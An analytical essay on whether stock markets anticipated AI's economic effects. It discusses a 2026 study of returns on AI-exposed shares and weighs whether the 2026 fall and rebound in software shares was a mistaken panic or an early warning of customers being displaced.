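If investors foresaw the effects of AI well, new models should surprise them in both directions about equally often. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026 to find companies whose shares tended to rise when people used more AI of any kind. Over the five days around a release by a leading laboratory, these shares beat the shares that showed this tendency least by an average of 1.7 percent. After adjusting for other common influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9 percent, which is weak evidence by the usual statistical standards.

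The favoured shares also gained in weeks without major releases. The difference in those weeks was 0.34 percent a week, which would compound to about 41 percent over 100 weeks. Borri and colleagues offer two interpretations. Investors may demand a higher return for holding shares that would suffer if AI disappointed, in which case the gains are a reward for risk and not evidence of forecasting. Or investors may have kept raising their estimates of how much AI would help some companies and hurt others.

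On the second interpretation, investors made the same error as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave AI's later successes very low odds, and kept making it for two years. The data cover only one period of rapid AI progress, so they cannot show which interpretation is right. A few years of slow progress would help distinguish the two, because shares that carry a reward for risk should do badly in those years.

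### A mistaken panic or an early warning

One interpretation of the rebound in software shares is that the panic was foolish and prices recovered once investors realized that most customers would stay. Investors had seen that agents could write programs cheaply and may have concluded that customers would stop buying software, but writing the code is often a small part of the cost of replacing a product. Purchases of packaged software were still growing in the latest national figures.

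The opposite reading is that investors were right in April but early. Business customers often sign contracts for one to three years, and they may need another year to test a replacement. Chegg's shares had also seemed to fall too far, but more than a year later its revenue had fallen to match. If software companies follow the same course, their shares will look overpriced at the highs of October 2026.

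Investors may also have been reasonable both times. Suppose a share is worth $100 if customers stay and $40 if they leave. A price of $70 means investors consider the two outcomes equally likely, and a price of $94 means they put the chance of customers leaving at 10 percent. If six months of news will move that chance from 50 percent to either 10 or 90 percent, a correct price of $70 will rise to $94 half the time and fall to $46 the other half. One rebound is therefore very weak evidence that the low price was wrong.

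Agents processed 17 times as many tokens, the units used to measure text and code, through OpenRouter in September 2026 as in February. The increase in useful work was probably smaller, because agents use far more tokens per request than chatbots and OpenRouter's customers are more technical than most. Even so, low adoption of agents is unlikely to explain why software shares recovered between April and October.

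An index can also hide the companies that matter most here. Microsoft rents out computing power for AI as well as selling office software, and a large enough rise in its shares could lift an index while the makers of simple tools stayed near their lows. A better test would follow each company separately and compare those that agents could replace most easily with others of similar size and growth:

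| Evidence over the next few years | Mistaken panic | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | Similar at both kinds of company | Fewer at the exposed ones, before renewals fall |
| Price paid per customer | Steady | Discounts at the exposed ones to stop customers leaving |
| Customers who leave | Mostly move to rival vendors | Mostly build their own version or use a general assistant |
| Shares that fell most in early 2026 | Recover most, and sales justify it | Recover with the rest, then fall again as results come in |

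The third row is the most informative but the hardest to observe, because vendors publish how many customers leave more often than where they go. Surveying former customers about what they now use would be more useful than collecting another year of index figures.

It will take time to tell whether the fall in share prices forecast displacement correctly. A drop in expected growth from 5 percent a year to 3 is enough to justify a fall of a third in a software company's share price, but its effect on revenue is small at first. After one year, revenue would be only 1.9 percent lower than if growth had stayed at 5 percent, a gap that a single large contract could hide. After ten years, it would be 17.5 percent lower.

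A risk of ruin is no easier to check. If 50 software companies each have a 2 percent chance of failing every year, and their failures are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that none fails in the first year and a less than 1 percent chance that none fails in five years. But one advance in agents could ruin many of them together after years without a failure, so even five years without one would not rule the risk out. The six months between the April low and the October highs were far too short to test either fear.
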